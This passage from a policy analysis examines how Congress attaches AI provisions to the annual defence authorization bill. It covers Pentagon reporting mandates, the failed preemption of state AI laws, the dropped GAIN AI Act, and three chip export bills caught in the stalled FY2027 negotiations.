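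The usual defence is that Congress needs information before it can write stronger rules. The history of Directive 3000.09 supports this, since three years of reporting requirements came before the Senate tried to write the policy into law. The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary panel that Congress created in the FY2019 defence act, also supports it. Two members of the House Armed Services Committee won nearly a dozen amendments to the FY2022 bill taken directly from the commission's recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. However, the commission's only job was to advise on AI, while the AGI committee's members also have to run the rest of the Pentagon.

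Reports also have little effect unless their readers act on them. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth about the AGI committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.–China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Such pressure will matter most after January 2027, when the committee will have eleven months left and no further report to write.

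Congress can also use harsher measures. The Senate's new bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Section 1535 has no such penalty. A provision that penalized late reports this way would be harder to ignore.

Long deadlines weaken these provisions too. The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing processes so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the Section 1533 framework is due, so the framework may arrive after officials have settled how they buy AI.

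### The pull towards the Pentagon

The defence bill also affects which AI problems Congress addresses. All four FY2026 sections govern the Pentagon's own systems or its suppliers. None limits what a private company may train or release to the public, although such companies make some of the most capable models.

Division E is the best evidence that a must-pass bill can enact civilian AI policy. It reached research agencies, universities and schools, and any company can use NIST's framework. It paid for research, coordinated agencies and produced voluntary guidance, but it did not regulate private developers, and AGORA classifies it as applying mainly to government. This probably helped it pass, because industry had little to oppose. Division E is therefore weak evidence that a binding rule for AI companies could pass the same way.

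Procurement rules can reach companies more directly. The FY2026 act bans some foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, from Pentagon use, and the security practices under Section 1513 could bind any contractor that develops or hosts AI for the department. A developer that improves its security to win a contract might also protect its commercial models, or it could build a separate, more secure system for the Pentagon and leave the rest of its business unchanged. A company that does not sell to the Pentagon can avoid the rules altogether.

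Buying power also gives the executive branch influence that Congress does not control. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a dispute over contract terms in which Directive 3000.09 featured prominently. According to Crowell & Moring, the June memorandum then directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Procurement can therefore push developers towards fewer restrictions on military use as easily as towards more safeguards, unless Congress specifies which it wants.

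The objection about defence focus is harder to answer than the one about weak mandates. Congress can strengthen a reporting requirement in the next year's bill, as it did with autonomous weapons, but a rule for private developers needs other committees' consent and must survive industry opposition. Proposals to override state AI laws and to control chip exports would affect AI companies far more directly, and have met much more resistance.

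## Disputed riders and the case against the method

Critics of riders object that Congress gives them less scrutiny than separate bills. They also point out that a few negotiators can drop a provision in private, and that a must-pass bill can stall. Recent AI cases illustrate each complaint, although some people have attacked the method in one case and used it in another.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

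Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, first tried to use the 2025 tax and spending bill. The version the House passed in May would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted voting for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed the provision, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to The Daily Signal.

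According to PYMNTS, supporters wanted one national standard because they feared that differing state rules would discourage investment and make it harder for American companies to compete with China. President Trump wrote that there "must be only One Rulebook". The argument has some force, since a developer usually offers the same model in every state and may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. But a moratorium only blocks state laws, so it doesn't create a national standard unless Congress also writes federal rules.

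House leaders revived the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws for the FY2026 NDAA in November 2025. A coalition of tech companies lobbied for it with the support of the White House's AI chief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The California Attorney General's office (2025) wrote to congressional leaders in opposition on 21 November, and an opposing letter released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025) followed five days later. A third letter, from Rep. Ross's office (2025), argued that a moratorium did not fit the purpose of the NDAA and would wipe out state protections for women and girls against AI-enabled harassment.

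These opponents may never have seen the wording of the proposal they were fighting. Its text was still unclear even after it failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chairman, had already objected that the four corners did not agree. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, because it needed a separate coalition to pass. Negotiators left preemption out of the final text, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Unlike an act of Congress, the order could not override those laws.

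The checks worked in this case, but the proposal was unusually well known. The Senate had rejected a version of it five months earlier, and state officials were watching for its return. An obscure rider would have had a better chance. The final text ran to more than 3,000 pages, according to MeriTalk. Members who found an objectionable provision in the few days before the vote could not have removed just that provision, as senators had done with the tax bill. The main protection was that negotiators needed votes from both parties, which does little to stop a rider that both parties' leaders accept.

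Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that claimed several wins in the same bill, celebrated the defeat. Its president, Brad Carson, condemned "another rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress", quoted in MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). Seven months later, the group welcomed the addition of three chip bills to the next NDAA package. These positions are compatible if the group objects to riders that nobody has examined. A House committee had already approved versions of all three chip bills, whereas the preemption proposal had no public text. Prior scrutiny seems a fairer test of a rider than whether it is attached to another bill.

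### Text that disappears in private talks

In October 2025, the Senate approved a rider that would have limited Nvidia's chip sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers fill American orders for advanced AI chips before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It would also have barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices. Senators adopted it in a manager's package of "noncontroversial" amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

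Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of AI chips, supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Nvidia argued that the act would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. By 20 November White House officials were urging members to reject the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited the Capitol on 3 December, and within days negotiators had left the act out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a massive lobbying win.

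The FIGHT China Act, John Cornyn's amendment on US investment in Chinese technology, was also in the Senate's bill but not the House's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). It survived, with support from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. The committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) listed it among the committee's priorities in the final act. The GAIN AI Act faced organised opposition from the White House and the world's most valuable company, which probably mattered more than its absence from the House bill.

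No member had to cast a recorded vote to remove the GAIN AI Act, so voters cannot easily hold anyone responsible. A rider's fate can also depend on an unrelated bargain. Negotiators in the same talks dropped a ban on a US central bank digital currency after it became tied to a separate housing package. House aides told Fox News that keeping both would have required unacceptable concessions.

Negotiators say in their defence that they have to drop many provisions to produce a bill that both chambers will pass. Private talks let members compromise without defending each concession in public, and negotiators dropped both the GAIN AI Act and preemption in the same talks. A separate bill is not an easy alternative either. Banks was still pressing Congress to pass the GAIN AI Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

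The defence is weaker when the public doesn't know a provision exists. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) revealed in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier that year. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, so an exemption could let AI developers cooperate in ways that would otherwise risk a lawsuit. Gold connects the effort to the debate over AI safety, where such cooperation might be useful. Depending on its wording, the exemption might also help large companies protect their position. Neither possibility has received much public debate, and in early December it was unclear whether the final bill would include the exemption.

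### Three chip bills in the FY2027 talks

In July 2026, Senate leaders put three chip export bills into the manager's package for the FY2027 NDAA. They chose proposals with more support in the House than the GAIN AI Act had in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with bipartisan support, including the Chip Security Act by 42–0.

| Bill | What it would do | Reported changes |
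|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders shortened the ban from two years |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, to detect smuggling | None reported |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and apply US controls to their companies if they do not act within 150 days | Servicing restricted machines in China would need US permission, instead of being banned |

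*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a 15 July news item from Sen. Jim Banks's office, describes the shorter ban. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the details on servicing. Congress changed important terms in both bills before either chamber had debated them on the floor, so even a rider that survives private talks may do less than its sponsors intended.

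The tech industry had months to argue for removing the provisions. On 3 September, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the NDAA. They argued that location tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's opposition. Nvidia and AMD also lobbied the administration to strip or soften the provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

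China had denounced the three measures soon after Senate leaders included them, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The Trump administration's position was less clear. The administration had not commented publicly when the bills were added to the package. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), but this did not rule out support for a ban on newer ones.

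On 17 November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a "clean" NDAA without the chip controls. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. A year earlier, opponents of preemption had similarly said that state AI laws had no place in a defence bill. In both cases, the people who objected to the method also opposed the policy. Chip controls have a better claim to a place in the NDAA than preemption does, since their supporters want to keep American chips from helping China's military.

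By then, political opinion had turned against Nvidia. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November that lawmakers and advocates considered the measures more likely to pass after news of a relationship between Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Scott opened the hearing by saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

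Scott endorsed the three measures the same day. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support. Scott was one of the four corners for export controls, and the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to Faisal. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December, but Bloomberg's reporting suggested they would within days.

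The bills' progress is a partial answer to the complaint about private talks, because a proposal that negotiators reject one year can return in a different form with broader support. But one chairman's consent remained in doubt for nearly five months after the bills entered the Senate package. The scandal that strengthened the bills' prospects was unrelated to how well Congress had drafted them, and advocates can't plan for such an event even if they prepare text and build support.

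### When the vehicle gets stuck

A rider can have every necessary approval and still fail if the bill carrying it does not pass. On 30 June 2026 the House rejected the proposed terms of debate for the FY2027 NDAA by 224 votes to 198. On 14 July a motion to begin debate on the Senate's version failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60. The House passed its bill on 22 July by only 216 to 212, with a separate bill on voting attached. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes the vote as largely along party lines.

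Senate Democrats blocked the bill because of the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget, according to NOTUS's *Senate Democrats Filibuster Defense Bill to Protest Iran War and Budget Hike*, so riders were not the main reason for the deadlock. Tim Kaine of Virginia, who had never voted against an NDAA, said Democrats would not take one up without a significant discussion of the war. Chris Murphy of Connecticut worried that people would see the bill as authorising the war. Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chairman, replied that Democrats were blocking a bill to which leaders were adding dozens of bipartisan amendments. Those amendments did not win enough Democratic votes to start the debate.

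The voting bill is better evidence that attachments can make passage harder. A contentious measure on elections gives the minority party another reason to oppose the whole bill, and the final text will need Democratic votes in the Senate. But the voting bill's effect on the House vote is hard to isolate, because Democrats also disliked the war and the spending total. The House's FY2026 bill had also passed fairly narrowly, before negotiators revised it and won over more members.

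The Senate's failure to begin debate also made the chip bills more dependent on private talks. Leaders had put them in a manager's package that senators could not adopt until the defence bill reached the floor. According to NOTUS, negotiators in past deadlocks have worked from the House's bill and the version approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee. That process can still produce a defence act, but provisions waiting in a floor package are included only if someone persuades the negotiators to add them. The delay also gave opponents more time, and the industry letter of 3 September arrived during it.

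Republicans also had the option of funding defence without Democratic votes through a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota suggested that Democratic obstruction would push the party toward one. This would have been less useful to advocates of AI riders, because Senate rules allow members to challenge provisions that have no real effect on the budget, and most AI policy would be vulnerable. Giving the Pentagon money this way would also take some pressure off Congress to finish the NDAA.

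The main answer to this objection is that Congress has enacted the defence bill every year, despite vetoes and earlier Senate deadlocks. Late passage is also normal, and on 5 December 2026 the FY2027 bill was not yet as late as the FY2026 act had been. A summer deadlock was therefore poor evidence that the FY2027 bill would fail. The record is less reassuring for the sponsor of any particular rider, because negotiators often rescue a troubled bill by dropping provisions that divide the parties. If they can't finish before the current Congress ends in early January, the chip bills will expire with the NDAA, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
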